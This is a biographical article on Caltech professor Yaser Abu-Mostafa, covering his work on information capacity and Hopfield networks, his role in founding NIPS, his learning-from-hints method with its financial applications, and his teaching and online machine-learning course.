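# The career of Yaser Abu-Mostafa, Caltech professor of machine learning

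## From Cairo University to the first NIPS conference, 1979 to 1987

Yaser Abu-Mostafa is an Egyptian-American computer scientist and electrical engineer who has taught at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) since 1983. He works on machine learning, and people outside Caltech know him mostly for his online course on the subject and for helping to start NeurIPS, now the largest conference in artificial intelligence. He came to the field from information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message or a memory can hold, and most of his early papers concern some version of that question.

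Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves at a task by finding patterns in data. Nobody can fully describe what a tree looks like, so a programmer who wants software to spot trees in photographs collects photographs labeled with the right answers. These are the training examples. An algorithm then adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. In a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, the algorithm changes the strengths of the connections. In *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Abu-Mostafa reduced the feasibility of learning to two questions: do the examples contain enough information to determine the right rule, and is there a fast way to construct the rule from them?

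A program is trained on examples so that it will do well on new data, but it can fit accidental patterns in the examples and then do worse on new data, which is called overfitting. Suppose a task has three yes-or-no inputs, which give eight possible cases, and the examples cover five. A network flexible enough to represent any rule can fill in the other three cases in eight different ways, all of which agree with the examples. Denker and Wittner (1987), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, made the general point that no network can be versatile enough to implement any function and also generalise from a small number of examples. Abu-Mostafa's classroom version, which he gave to Rothenberg (1997) in *Gifted Teacher builds on the basics*, is that if you have two models, "you pick the smaller."

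All of this is now called artificial intelligence, but in 1983 the people doing it avoided the term. Fesenmaier, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, quotes Abu-Mostafa as saying that nobody would admit to working in AI because "it had promised much and delivered little." The neurobiologist James Bower (2024), who took part in the early neural-network movement, recalled in a mailing-list post that the leading figures in AI had strongly resisted programs that find their own solutions, such as neural networks, because nobody could explain those solutions in the way they wanted.

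### Degrees, posts and the thesis

Abu-Mostafa earned a bachelor's degree at Cairo University in 1979 and a master's in electrical engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1981. His interest in Caltech came from his father, an aeronautical engineer and, according to Rothenberg, a fan of Theodore von Kármán, the aerodynamicist who built Caltech's reputation in that field. Abu-Mostafa finished his doctorate there in 1983 under Demetri Psaltis, an electrical engineer who worked on optical computing, and won the Clauser Prize, which Caltech gives for the year's most original doctoral thesis.

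Abu-Mostafa never left Caltech. He stayed on first as the Garrett Research Fellow in Electrical Engineering and became an assistant professor later in 1983, according to Caltech's *Watson Lecture on May 24* (2023). He became an associate professor in 1989 and a full professor in 1994, according to his faculty page, Caltech's *Yaser S. Abu-Mostafa*.

The thesis, *Complexity of Information Extraction* (1983), centres on the distinction between available and accessible information. A photograph holds more than enough information to settle whether it shows a tree, but extracting the answer is hard. In the journal paper on the same subject, *The Complexity of Information Extraction* (1986), Abu-Mostafa traced the difficulty to the lack of any concise definition of "tree", so a program that recognises trees must contain a long one, at least implicitly. This raises the question of what computational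 resources such a program needs.

To get at this he treated a recognition problem as a Boolean function, a rule that takes N yes-or-no inputs (pixels, say) and returns yes or no. He then measured each function in four ways:

- its cost, when an engineer builds it from memory devices;
- its randomness, meaning its lack of any short description;
- its entropy, roughly the number of dimensions that its inputs really have;
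- its complexity, which depends on how far it breaks down into smaller functions.

He put all four measures on one scale from 0 to about N bits, and his main result is that the four values are nearly equal for almost all functions. A problem without a short description is therefore also hard to solve, with its description length and difficulty about equal in bits, and looking for a trick will not usually help.

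Roughly 2 to the power 2ᴷ functions have an entropy near K bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten inputs, and only about 2³², or four billion, have an entropy near five bits. A function picked at random is almost certainly about as hard as a ten-input function can be. On Abu-Mostafa's account, natural problems are easier because they are only partly random and have low entropy for their number of inputs. Tolerating a few errors makes such problems much easier to compute, but it doesn't help with a high-entropy function. Some high-entropy functions are exceptions to the general rule because they have short descriptions, and even partial structure of this sort reduces complexity substantially.

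Abu-Mostafa's thesis committee included the information theorists Robert McEliece and Edward Posner and the chip designer Carver Mead.

### How much a Hopfield network can store

In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist who was then a Caltech professor of chemistry and biology, published a neural network that works as a memory. The network recovers a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy of it, whereas an ordinary computer finds an item by its address or by searching a list. In *The Roots of Neural Networks*, Clavin traces the idea to the Ising model of magnetism, in which the spins of neighbouring electrons influence one another until the material settles into a state of low energy.

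The network has N units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and every two units are joined by a connection with a positive or negative strength. To store a pattern, the network sets the strength between two units to +1 if they agree in the pattern and to −1 if they disagree. For several patterns, it adds up these numbers. To recall a pattern, the network starts from the damaged version and updates its units one at a time. Each update multiplies the state of every other unit by the strength of its connection to the unit being updated, then adds up the results. The unit turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. When no update changes anything, the network has reached a stable state, which is its answer.

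A four-unit network that stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) can recover it from a copy with the last unit wrong, (+1, +1, −1, +1). The fourth unit's connections to the others have strengths of −1, −1 and +1, so its total is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, and it switches to −1. The totals for the other three units agree with their current states, so they stay the same and the pattern is restored. Hopfield's energy is a single number for the whole network, calculated by multiplying the two states and the connection strength for every pair of units, adding the products, and reversing the sign. In this example it falls from 0 to −6. No update can raise the energy, and a finite network has finitely many states, so the process has to stop. It may not stop at a useful state, however, because the mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1) is just as stable as the pattern but was never stored.

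In *Information capacity of the Hopfield model*, Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques (1985) proved that a designer can make at most N arbitrary patterns stable in a network of N units. The two-unit case can be checked by hand. Among any three of the four possible states, two must match in one unit and differ in the other. For both to be stable, the unit that differs would have to be both on and off in response to the same input, which is impossible, so three patterns cannot all be stable. Two patterns can be stable if they are opposites. A connection strength of +1 keeps (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) stable, and a strength of −1 does the same for the other pair. But (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) cannot both be stable, for the same reason as before, so some sets of N patterns cannot be made stable.

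The theorem's limit applies only to arbitrary patterns, meaning patterns that somebody other than the designer chooses. If six units are connected in three separate pairs, each with a strength of +1, every state in which partners agree is stable. This network has eight stable states and only six units, but it does not break the theorem, because the designer had no say in which eight they were.

Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques also estimated the total information that the network can hold at of the order of N³ bits. This is far more than the stable patterns contain. In a network of a hundred units, a hundred patterns of a hundred bits each come to 10,000 bits, which is N², while N³ is a million. The extra factor of N can be explained by counting the rules available to the units. Each unit applies a threshold rule to the other N − 1, and there are at most about 2 to the power N² such rules, so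 the choice of a rule can hold up to N² bits. With N units, the limit is N³. This figure covers every way in which one network's behaviour can differ from another's, including all the paths by which it settles, and the stable patterns are a small part of that.

A practical difficulty is that the network has only about N²/2 connections, so to hold N³ bits, each connection strength would need a precision that grows with N. Both results concern the best that any choice of strengths could achieve, so they do not show how well Hopfield's own recipe for setting the strengths performs. McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987) analysed that recipe in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, including the case in which the strengths can take only a few values.

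Connections are also a problem for hardware. Connecting every pair among a thousand units takes 499,500 connections, and wires on a flat chip interfere with one another. Beams of light can cross without disturbing each other, which makes optical parts attractive for building neural networks. Abu-Mostafa and Psaltis presented the idea to general readers in "Optical Neural Computers", a 1987 article in *Scientific American*. Laboratory work was also under way, and the papers from the first NIPS conference, listed in dblp's *NIPS 1987*, include experimental demonstrations of such machines by Ken Hsu, David Brady and Psaltis.

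### From a workshop of 75 to Denver

Shortly after Hopfield's paper appeared in 1982, Abu-Mostafa, still a doctoral student, organised a workshop at Caltech on the model and its implications, and 75 people came. According to Fesenmaier, small gatherings continued for two more years, and then in 1986 Psaltis and Bell Labs hosted a larger meeting of about 150 scientists in Santa Barbara. "That's when we realized ..." Abu-Mostafa recalled.

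The next step was a public conference, with Posner, a Caltech professor and chief technologist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as general chair and Abu-Mostafa, then thirty, as program chair. Posner had good connections in the Information Theory Group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and the group agreed to sponsor the event. According to Abu-Mostafa's account on Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, this is why the conference's title has "Information Processing" in it rather than "Computation". The organisers nearly dropped the name because "Nips" had once been a slur against a nationality, but they decided that the usage was long dead. The conference became NeurIPS in 2018 because of another unfortunate meaning of the acronym.

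They also moved the conference from Boulder to Denver at the last minute, and a bibliography of the period in VisionBib's *12.14.4 B.4. Optical processing* still lists it in Boulder. The booklet that IEEE (1987) printed for the conference schedules it for 8 to 12 November at a Sheraton hotel in Denver, followed by a workshop at the Copper Mountain ski resort until the 15th, and lists the American Physical Society as cosponsor. The full title was "Neural Information Processing Systems – Natural and Synthetic", and Abu-Mostafa chose the opening speakers to match. Mead spoke on the engineering side, about networks for processing sensory signals in real time, and Terry Sejnowski covered biological applications. About 600 people attended, including biologists, mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists.

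The IEEE had held its own new conference in the field, the first International Conference on Neural Networks, in San Diego in June of that year. *IEEE CIS History* lists Stephen Grossberg as the conference's chair and Bart Kosko as head of its program committee. Newcomers could choose where to send their work, which may help explain how Abu-Mostafa went about his job. He told Fesenmaier that he "sweated bullets" over the program because the success of NIPS depended on the quality of the research. When he wanted to reject a paper by one of the organisers, Posner told him "you can't go through life like this" and let it in, the only time anyone overruled him on the program.

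### "Connectivity Versus Entropy"

Abu-Mostafa also insisted that posters should count for as much as talks, and he presented his only paper as a poster to show that he meant it. *Connectivity versus Entropy* (1988) examines how many connections each unit in a neural network needs. In the theory of switching circuits, very few are enough, because an engineer can build every Boolean function out of two-input gates. Abu-Mostafa proved that this no longer holds when the network has to learn from examples.

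In his model, an environment produces only h of the 2ᴺ possible patterns of N bits. Its entropy is the base-2 logarithm of h, the number of bits needed to single out one pattern. Training loads the patterns into the network one bit per unit. The learning is local, meaning that a unit has access only to its own bit and those of the units directly connected to it, K bits in all. The theorem holds in the limit of large networks. If K is smaller than the entropy, the unit receives practically the same data in every environment and so can learn nothing about the one it is in. If K is larger, the unit receives almost completely different data from any two randomly chosen environments.

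This follows from a counting argument. The unit's K bits can take 2ᴷ values. If h, the number of patterns in the environment, is 2ᴷ⁺¹⁰, each value turns up about 1,024 times, whichever patterns the environment contains. If h is only 2ᴷ⁻¹⁰, at most one value in 1,024 can turn up, and which ones do depends on the environment. Abu-Mostafa measured how much two environments differ in the bits available to a single unit, on a scale from 0 to 1. He proved that the average difference is below 0.05 when the entropy exceeds K by ten bits, and above 0.998 when it is ten bits less than K.

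The theorem assumes that learning is local. Abu-Mostafa conceded that this was a strong assumption that excluded the more sophisticated methods already in use, though he thought it might suit biology better. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks today, sends error signals from the output back through every layer, so the theorem does not apply to it. A follow-up, *Lower bound for connectivity in local-learning neural networks* (1988), removed a restriction on what the units could load but kept the locality requirement.

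### Who founded NIPS

Fesenmaier starts the history of the conference with the 1982 workshop, as does Clavin, who writes that Abu-Mostafa "initiated" it. Other histories start in 1986 at Snowbird, a Utah ski resort where Caltech and Bell Labs ran a yearly invitation-only meeting on neural networks. The proposal for a wider conference first came up there. In The Transmitter's *The origins of COSYNE*, a neuroscientist also recalls that NIPS grew out of the Snowbird meeting, but was open to anyone.

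These accounts overlap considerably. In both, Caltech and Bell Labs hosted a 1986 meeting. The dispute over whether it took place in Santa Barbara or Snowbird may reflect two meetings in one series, or someone may have misremembered the location. Abu-Mostafa is also connected to the Snowbird account, at least through his paper in *Neural Networks for Computing*, the 1986 volume that John Denker edited. The main disagreement is about whether the 1982 workshop was the first in the series of meetings that led to NIPS. The evidence that it was comes from two articles in the same Caltech magazine, and both draw on interviews with Abu-Mostafa about forty years later, so the claim rests on one person's recollections. The workshop could have happened just as he describes and still have been one of several beginnings.

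Abu-Mostafa is usually called the conference's program chair and co-founder. The histories agree that he was program chair in 1987, in charge of selecting papers and speakers. The title "co-founder" needs more support, because it implies that the conference exists partly because of him. It is fair if others are credited too. Posner found the sponsor, chaired the whole event and later established the foundation that still runs it. Psaltis and Bell Labs had put on the meeting that led the Caltech group to aim for something larger. Bower and Larry Jackel brought in the neuroscientists and the physicists through their professional societies, and a biography of Bower at the Helix Center lists him among the original organisers. Dana Anderson edited the 871-page proceedings, *Neural information processing systems* (1988), in which Abu-Mostafa's paper comes first because the order is alphabetical.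 For the second conference, Posner and Abu-Mostafa handed the organising to Sejnowski.

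## Learning from hints and forecasting for banks, from 1988

Abu-Mostafa began advising Citibank on machine learning in 1988 and went on to test his research in finance. In an account for Caltech, he recalled that financial firms approached researchers because they wanted to predict markets, and that he saw a chance to use their data to improve machine learning. He thought finance had better records than any other field, and he was able to work with data on credit card approvals and exchange rates.

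Even good records can make poor training examples. A program that forecasts an exchange rate might take past prices as its input, but the rate also depends on news, rumours and who is buying. A good forecast of whether the rate will rise or fall is therefore right only slightly more than half the time, whereas a good program for reading printed characters is right almost every time. Abu-Mostafa writes in *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* that this low accuracy matters less than the difficulty of telling a good rule from a bad one.

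A useful rule might be right on 55% of days. A rule that amounts to tossing a coin has an 18% chance of being right on at least 55 days out of 100, so a program that tries a thousand such rules will find about 180 that look useful. If useful rules were right 95% of the time, practically no coin-tossing rule would pass for one. A thousand days of prices would cut the 18% to about one in a thousand, but that is four years of trading, and the older prices may reflect habits that traders have since dropped. Overfitting is therefore hard to avoid, and a better algorithm can't add information that isn't in the data. Abu-Mostafa remarked that simple rules such as a moving average often beat elaborate learning programs.

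### Hints and virtual examples

His remedy was to add information from outside the data. A hint is a property of the correct function that people know independently of the training examples. For instance, a picture of a tree still shows a tree if the tree moves to the left, and a higher salary should not make a loan applicant look riskier. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) formally defined a hint as a set of functions that includes the correct one. Learning the hint means adjusting the program until its function is in that set, or close to it.

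Abu-Mostafa recommended building a hint directly into the program when possible, because this gives the full benefit of the hint. His method was for the remaining cases, especially problems with several hints of different kinds. He had published a version for invariances, such as the shifted tree, in 1990. Other groups were also using prior knowledge to train networks, and his 1992 paper cites several of them. He added a common format that could accommodate practically any hint.

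The format has two parts, a way of generating virtual examples and a measure of how badly the network violates the hint on each one. For the hint that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, a virtual example is any input x together with its opposite, −x. The error on this example is (g(x) + g(−x))², where g is the function the network currently computes. A network that returns 0.6 for x and −0.2 for −x has an error of 0.16, and training might move the two outputs to 0.4 and −0.4, where the error is zero.

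The programmer can do this without knowing the right answer for x, and x can be made up. Real examples with known answers are scarce, but a programmer can generate as many virtual ones as the training requires. The virtual examples don't show whether 0.4 is correct, so the network still has to learn that from real data. In a simpler version, now called data augmentation, the programmer applies the hint to the real examples and adds the results to the training set.

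Training then minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the real examples and on each hint. The weights matter because a network can learn one hint thoroughly while learning the examples and other hints poorly. Abu-Mostafa's simplest solution was to rotate through the hints, and another was to train on whichever had the largest error. His most elaborate method, Adaptive Minimization, estimates the network's overall error several times, leaving out a different hint each time. The algorithm trains next on the hint whose omission gives the lowest estimate, because the network has learned that hint least well. He thought of this the night before a talk, just after finding out that his slot was ten minutes longer than he had expected.

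### The currency experiment

For currency trading he used a symmetry hint. When the dollar rises against the German mark, the mark falls against the dollar, so a chart of the exchange rate looks upside down from the German side. If a pattern in the chart predicts a rise, the inverted pattern should predict an equal fall. This assumes that both currencies respond to their own price histories in the same way, which might be false, for example if a central bank defends one of them. Abu-Mostafa answered that the ultimate test of a hint is whether it improves performance.

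He ran that test on the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc, with data from April 1988 to November 1990. Each network received the closing prices of the previous 21 days. It was trained on 500 days to maximise total return, then traded on the following 253 days, about a year. He repeated this more than 150 times per currency. Without borrowing, the networks made roughly 5% a year without the hint and 10% with it, and returns improved for all four currencies. Only about half the trades were right, so the average gain must have been larger than the average loss.

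These returns account for trading costs, both the spread between buying and selling prices and the average slippage, which is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. The networks were in the market about half the time and held each position for about four days, or about 32 trades a year. At that rate, a cost of 0.1% per trade would take more than three percentage points off the annual return, so a backtest without costs could have made a losing system look profitable. Even with costs included, a backtest assumes that the trader's own orders do not move the price, and average slippage is a poor guide to the worst days.

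Abu-Mostafa tested whether the symmetry hint helped because of its content or only because it restricted the network, since any restriction can reduce overfitting. When he replaced it with a "noise" hint, which paired the same inputs with random outputs, returns were about the same as with no hint. A false hint, based on the opposite of the symmetry, did worse than no hint. These results are fairly good evidence that the hint's content made the difference.

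The results are weaker evidence that the system would have gone on making money. Abu-Mostafa called the improvement statistically significant, but his calculation treated the runs as independent although they all used prices from the same 32 months. Three of the four currencies were European and tended to move together against the dollar. The prices were also already known when he published, so the test cannot rule out that earlier trials on them influenced the design. He did not claim that hints could overcome the limit on how well past prices predict future ones. He noted that believers in efficient markets put that limit at zero.

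### Monotonicity and credit cards

A second kind of hint is monotonicity. For example, if two credit applicants are identical except that one earns less, the lower earner should not get the larger credit line. Each virtual example is a pair of made-up applicants. The error is zero if the network ranks them correctly, and otherwise it is the square of the difference between its two outputs.

Sill and Abu-Mostafa made the first practical tests of the idea in *Monotonicity Hints* (1996). One test used 666 applicants and six numerical features from a public set of credit card records. They split the records at random 200 times into 550 for training and 116 for testing, and averaged the results. An ordinary neural network misclassified 24.6% of the test applicants, compared with 23.7% for a simple linear model. Early stopping, a standard remedy that halts training when errors on a separate set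 of examples are lowest, reduced the network's error rate to 23.4%. With the hint, the error rate was 21.8%.

This comparison is harder than the one in the currency experiment, because the hint was tested against early stopping, an established remedy for overfitting, as well as against a network with no remedy. The gain over early stopping was only about two applicants in each test group of 116. The hint was also less independent of the data than the definition requires. The lender had kept the meaning of the features confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa assumed that they were quantities such as salary and debt, and fitted a linear model to the training data to find the direction of each feature's effect. Their only contribution from outside the data was the belief that each feature works in one direction only.

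In the other test, networks used the results of five blood tests to estimate how many drinks a day each of 345 patients consumed. The error was scaled so that predicting the average for everyone would give 1.0. The hint reduced the error from 0.871 with early stopping to 0.830, so most of the variation between patients remained unexplained.

### Citibank, NeuroDollars and the conferences

Abu-Mostafa advised Citibank for nine years, according to his Caltech page. The currency paper also lists him at NeuroDollars, Inc., a California company that he was chairing by 1995. Neither firm appears to have published trading results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the symmetry hint made money in real trading or how much of Citibank's business used his methods. He has said that finance was the most impressive application of neural networks for five to ten years, and that firms kept much of the work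 proprietary. That secrecy would explain the lack of published results, but it also makes his claim about finance hard to check.

Abu-Mostafa chaired the second and fourth meetings of Neural Networks in the Capital Markets, held in Pasadena in 1994 and 1996. The *Final Call for Papers* that Moody (1996) circulated for the fourth meeting lists Caltech and London Business School as sponsors. Authors were to post five copies of a summary to Abu-Mostafa. He then co-edited a selection of the papers, published as Weigend, Abu-Mostafa and Refenes (1998), *Decision Technologies for Financial Engineering*.

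By its sixth meeting, at New York University in January 1999, the series was called Computational Finance. NYU Stern's call for papers, *Computational Finance (CF99)*, lists Abu-Mostafa as general chair and says the meeting had outgrown its original emphasis on neural networks. Only one of the thirteen contributed talks listed in Weigend's *Computational Finance CF99 Program and Registration* (1998) has neural networks in its title. The meeting drew several hundred people, and the hedge fund founder David E. Shaw gave one of the keynotes. The economist Halbert White taught a tutorial on data snooping, the mistake of trying many rules on the same past prices and trusting the one that happened to work.

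A model of interest rates can fit market prices closely even when its parameters are meaningless. Abu-Mostafa (2001), in *Financial model calibration using consistency hints*, used hints to force the parameters to be valid, with applications to yen swaps and US dollar yields. Economists identify recessions only months after they begin. James, Abu-Mostafa and Qiao (2019), in *Machine Learning for Recession Prediction and Dynamic Asset Allocation*, trained a support vector machine, a method that can work with few examples, to detect them as they happen. It detected all six US recessions between 1973 and 2018. Shifting money between stocks and bonds on its signals returned an average of 0.85 percentage points a year more than a comparison portfolio. This was again a test on past data, and six recessions are very few to judge by. Abu-Mostafa has said that crashes like that of 2008 are too rare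 for such systems to predict well.

### Generative Hints

In 2025 he returned to the original method with a new source of virtual examples. Random numbers work well enough as made-up price histories or loan applicants, but random pixels look like static, and a network that treats static consistently may still treat photographs inconsistently. In *Generative Hints*, Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu (2025) instead used an image generator, StyleGAN3, which they trained on the same photographs as the classifier. For each picture it produced, they made an altered copy by flipping and rotating it, changing its brightness or cropping it, and penalised the classifier if its predictions for the two differed.

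Most image classifiers already learn such invariances through data augmentation, so the baseline applied the same kinds of alteration to the real photographs. One setting differed in the tests of flipping and rotation, where the baseline flipped half of its training images and the hinted version flipped all of them. The table shows the percentage of test images that two common types of network, ViT-B and Swin-B, classified correctly, averaged over the three kinds of hint and five runs of each.

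| Photographs | ViT-B | ViT-B with hints | Swin-B | Swin-B with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90.15 | 90.77 | 92.30 | 92.95 |
| Aircraft | 83.77 | 85.09 | 91.17 | 91.53 |
| Birds | 88.09 | 88.75 | 90.30 | 90.88 |
| Flowers | 98.99 | 99.46 | 99.60 | 99.67 |

The gains are small but consistent. The largest, for ViT-B on aircraft, is about 45 more correct answers on 3,400 test images, though switching to Swin-B without hints helps far more. Dimnaku and colleagues tuned the strength of the hint on the car photographs, so the other three sets are a fairer test. The comparison also doesn't show how much the generated pictures contribute, since the same penalty can apply to pairs of real photographs.

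They also tried the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They used only small shifts and rotations, because brightness can carry medical meaning and cropping might remove the evidence of disease. The mean squared error fell by an average of 1.29% in relative terms. Seven of the nine categories improved, with the largest gain, 3.2%, in detecting support devices. The other two, pleural effusion and "no finding", got worse by about half a percent.

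The method depends on the quality of the generator. In a test on the car photographs, the benefit held while the generator's pictures were close to real ones and declined as they got worse. The flower generator was the weakest of the four for the photograph sets, and it had the fewest pictures to learn from, 2,040. Abu-Mostafa devised hints for problems with too little data, but a shortage of data also makes it harder to train a good generator.

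## Teaching at Caltech and online, 1983 to 2012

Abu-Mostafa first spoke in front of an audience in 1983, when he presented his doctoral research. He is shy, and he remembers being "a nervous wreck" at that talk, though it went well. When he began teaching later that year, his father advised him to be himself in the classroom and to find other work if that failed. By 1997, when Rothenberg interviewed him and several of his former students, Abu-Mostafa had won nearly every teaching award at Caltech.

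He told Rothenberg that he understands a subject either not at all or very well, with little in between. Once he has prepared a class, he knows the material well enough to memorise the lecture as a story. He does this because looking at notes breaks his concentration. He can memorise about an hour at most, so he prefers one-hour classes.

He also leaves a lot out of his lectures. He argues that if a lecturer makes ten points, students give each a tenth of their attention, so if five don't matter, half their attention is wasted. Before class he writes the highlights of the previous lecture on the board, then begins by briefly reviewing them, a habit he took from Herbert Ryser, a mathematician who had taught him at Caltech. Ruth Sivilotti, a former student, called the summaries "roadmaps" and remembered thinking about them while she waited for class to start. Another former student, Jack Lutz,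 became a professor of computer science at Iowa State and begins his own classes the same way.

Teaching still made him nervous after fourteen years. He wished he could "leave every class with a small smile instead of euphoria or misery." New courses were the most stressful, but he got bored with a course once he had taught it several times.

Abu-Mostafa valued a full lecture hall more than any other honour. Early in his career he finished an undergraduate course in nine weeks and told the class that he would spend the tenth on stochastic processes, the mathematics of quantities that vary randomly over time. The material would not be on the exam, and Caltech undergraduates often skip lectures, but they filled the room that week.

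### Awards and the Hertz fellowship

Caltech's undergraduate student association, ASCIT, gave Abu-Mostafa its teaching award in 1986, 1989 and 1991. The Graduate Student Council gave him its teaching award in 1995 and, according to his Caltech page, again in 2002. He also won the Keck Foundation's teaching award in 1994 and the Richard P. Feynman Prize in 1996. Caltech awards the Feynman Prize, endowed by Ione and Robert Paradise, to one professor a year. Students and faculty make the nominations (Svitil, 2011, *Plenty of Room at the Blackboard*).

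The Feynman Prize committee chose him unanimously, praising his "no-frills teaching" with only chalk and voice and his habit of approaching a subject in several ways so that each student could find one that worked (Caltech, *1995-96 Richard P. Feynman Prize for Excellence in Teaching*). Five of his seven awards came from student bodies. Those five are good evidence that students liked his classes, but they don't measure how much students learned.

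In 2005 the Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students in science and engineering, established a permanent fellowship in Abu-Mostafa's name. The foundation's *Create Your Lasting Legacy* lists the donors as Ray Sidney and John Wakerly and the current holder as Kaylie Hausknecht, who became a fellow in 2024. Donors choose the names of these fellowships. At current rates, a $1 million endowment pays for one new fellow every five years.

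### When success on a sample means something

In 1997, Abu-Mostafa first taught Learning Systems, which became his best-known course. According to Caltech's *Teaching*, more than 3,000 students from over 20 majors have taken it on campus. The course's main subject is overfitting, and it covers when success on a sample is evidence about new cases.

Suppose a bank has a rule for predicting which borrowers will default. It tries the rule on 1,000 past borrowers, chosen at random, and the rule is wrong about 10% of them. This is the sample error. The true error is the rate at which the rule would be wrong across all such borrowers, which the bank cannot observe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by more than some tolerance e. For a sample of N cases, that chance is at most

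2 exp(−2e²N).

With N = 1,000 and e = 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the bound is about 0.013, so the bank can be fairly confident that the true error is between 5% and 15%. The formula contains nothing about borrowers or the rule's complexity, but it requires a random sample from the population the bank cares about and a rule the bank settled on before looking at the sample.

A learning program breaks the second condition, because it uses the sample to choose among many candidate rules, and the winner may only be lucky, like the coin-tossing rules for exchange rates. With M candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading sample error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so the bound becomes

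2M exp(−2e²N).

With 100 candidates, the bound is about 1.35, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1. In this example, the guarantee disappears at 75 candidates. The chosen rule may still be excellent, but the bank can't conclude that from this formula. More data lowers the bound quickly, and with 2,000 borrowers it would be 0.009 for 100 candidates.

Abu-Mostafa advises picking the smaller of two models that fit the sample equally well, because the one with fewer candidate rules comes with the stronger guarantee. Hints also strengthen the guarantee by ruling out candidates that people already know to be wrong.

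Most models have infinitely many candidates, since even a straight line can have any slope. In the course, Abu-Mostafa therefore counts only the different ways a model can label the sample. A straight line can divide three points into yes and no in all eight possible ways if the points are not in a row, but it can divide four points in at most 14 of the 16 possible ways. The largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is three for a straight line. If this dimension is finite, the number of labelings eventually grows much more slowly than the exponential term shrinks, so a large enough sample always gives a guarantee.

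One homework question asked for the VC dimension, the largest number of points a model can label in every possible yes-or-no combination, of a triangle that labels everything inside it yes. The answer is seven, because when seven points are evenly spaced around a circle, the points labeled no form at most three groups, and each side of the triangle can cut off one group. Eight points around a circle can alternate between yes and no, which makes four groups to cut off with only three sides.

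Modern neural networks are far too large for the simple bound to be useful. A network with a million connection strengths, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings. At a tolerance of 0.05, the formula guarantees nothing until the network is trained on about 4.4 billion examples. Current networks have many more than a million connections, yet they do well on new data after training on far fewer examples than the formula requires.

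Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that established theory can explain this. The simple bound treats all candidate rules alike, but a more flexible version gives each rule its own share of the allowed risk, fixed before anyone sees the data, with larger shares for simpler rules. A rule that can be described in 100 bits then needs about 15,000 examples to get the same guarantee as a single fixed rule with 1,000, however many other rules the network could have represented. On Wilson's account, large networks generalise because they combine great flexibility with a preference for simple solutions.

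If Wilson is right, "pick the smaller" is still good advice about the rule a network learns, though poor advice about the network's size. Abu-Mostafa took a similar interest in short descriptions in his thesis. The bound cannot show that training favours simple rules, so researchers have to check this on actual networks.

### The 2012 broadcast and the textbook

By 2012 the course was called Learning from Data, and Abu-Mostafa decided to put it online. He looked at existing online courses and concluded that some were taught to a lower standard to attract large audiences. He told ENGenious, the magazine of Caltech's engineering division, that he had kept his own online course at "the exact level of my Caltech course." Almost 150 Caltech students took the course that year.

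The course was the first that Caltech had broadcast live. The lectures began on April 3 and streamed every Tuesday and Thursday on the video site Ustream. Abu-Mostafa gave 18 lectures of about an hour each, without second takes, and each was followed by questions from the online audience. Viewers needed basic probability, matrices and calculus, and could also do eight homework sets and a final exam.

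Abu-Mostafa had won a prize for his chalk lectures, but he used slides for the recorded course because he thought a whiteboard would not suit video. He believed that people follow an argument at about the speed at which a lecturer writes, so he made almost 3,000 slides, each adding a little to the one before, to reproduce that pace. Multiple-choice homework that a computer could grade was also difficult to write. When he watched the recordings, he found that his impressions of how a class had gone were sometimes wrong.

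The textbook, *Learning from data* (2012), is subtitled "a short course" and has 201 pages. Abu-Mostafa wrote it with Malik Magdon-Ismail, a former Caltech graduate student who was by then a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University. All three used it as the main text for their courses at their universities. It concentrates on theory, linear models and overfitting, and online chapters cover further techniques. It gives only about a paragraph to Bayesian methods, which other textbooks treat as central to the field.

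In one of its examples, a trader sets aside a quarter of the historical data on the dollar-pound exchange rate and trains a system on the rest. The system makes money on the data set aside but loses money in real trading. The trader made the easy mistake of rescaling the prices to a standard average and spread before dividing them, which let the test data influence the training. The Hoeffding bound for a single rule no longer applies, because the rule is not independent of the data used to check it.

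### Viewers, participants and people who finished

By the time of the 2012 interview, the course had more than 60,000 subscribers on iTunes U, Apple's service for university lectures. In 2013 Caltech reported more than 200,000 participants, and it now claims over a million. By late 2026 the course had more than 9 million views according to its own page, or more than 8 million according to other Caltech pages.

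These figures don't show how many people finished the course. Watching the whole course adds at least 18 views, so nine million views could represent at most half a million complete viewings. The real number must be lower, because many people watch one or two lectures and stop. Abu-Mostafa said in 2012 that "many people completed the course" but gave no number, and Caltech does not appear to have published one.

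Completion rates for other courses of the period allow a rough estimate of how many people finished this one. eCampus News (2014) reported that 43,196 of 841,687 registrants, or about 5%, finished the first 17 courses from Harvard and MIT on edX, a non-profit platform for online courses. Jordan, who collected figures from the three largest platforms, put the average at 6.5%. At a 5% rate, 10,000 of the 200,000 participants of 2013 would have finished, but this course was harder than most, and "participant" may not mean the same as "registrant".

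In *To MOOC or not to MOOC*, Abu-Mostafa warned that judging courses by student numbers gives universities a reason to dilute them. He also opposed for-profit platforms because a company's duty to maximise profit could override academic standards. When he ran the course on edX, online and campus students took it at the same time, with the same lectures, homework and discussion forum. In *Parallel Sessions*, he described the aim as "mass targeting of talent" rather than mass education. Many of the online students dropped out, according to Times Higher Education's *A Mooc that is a ‘replica of the campus version’* (2014).

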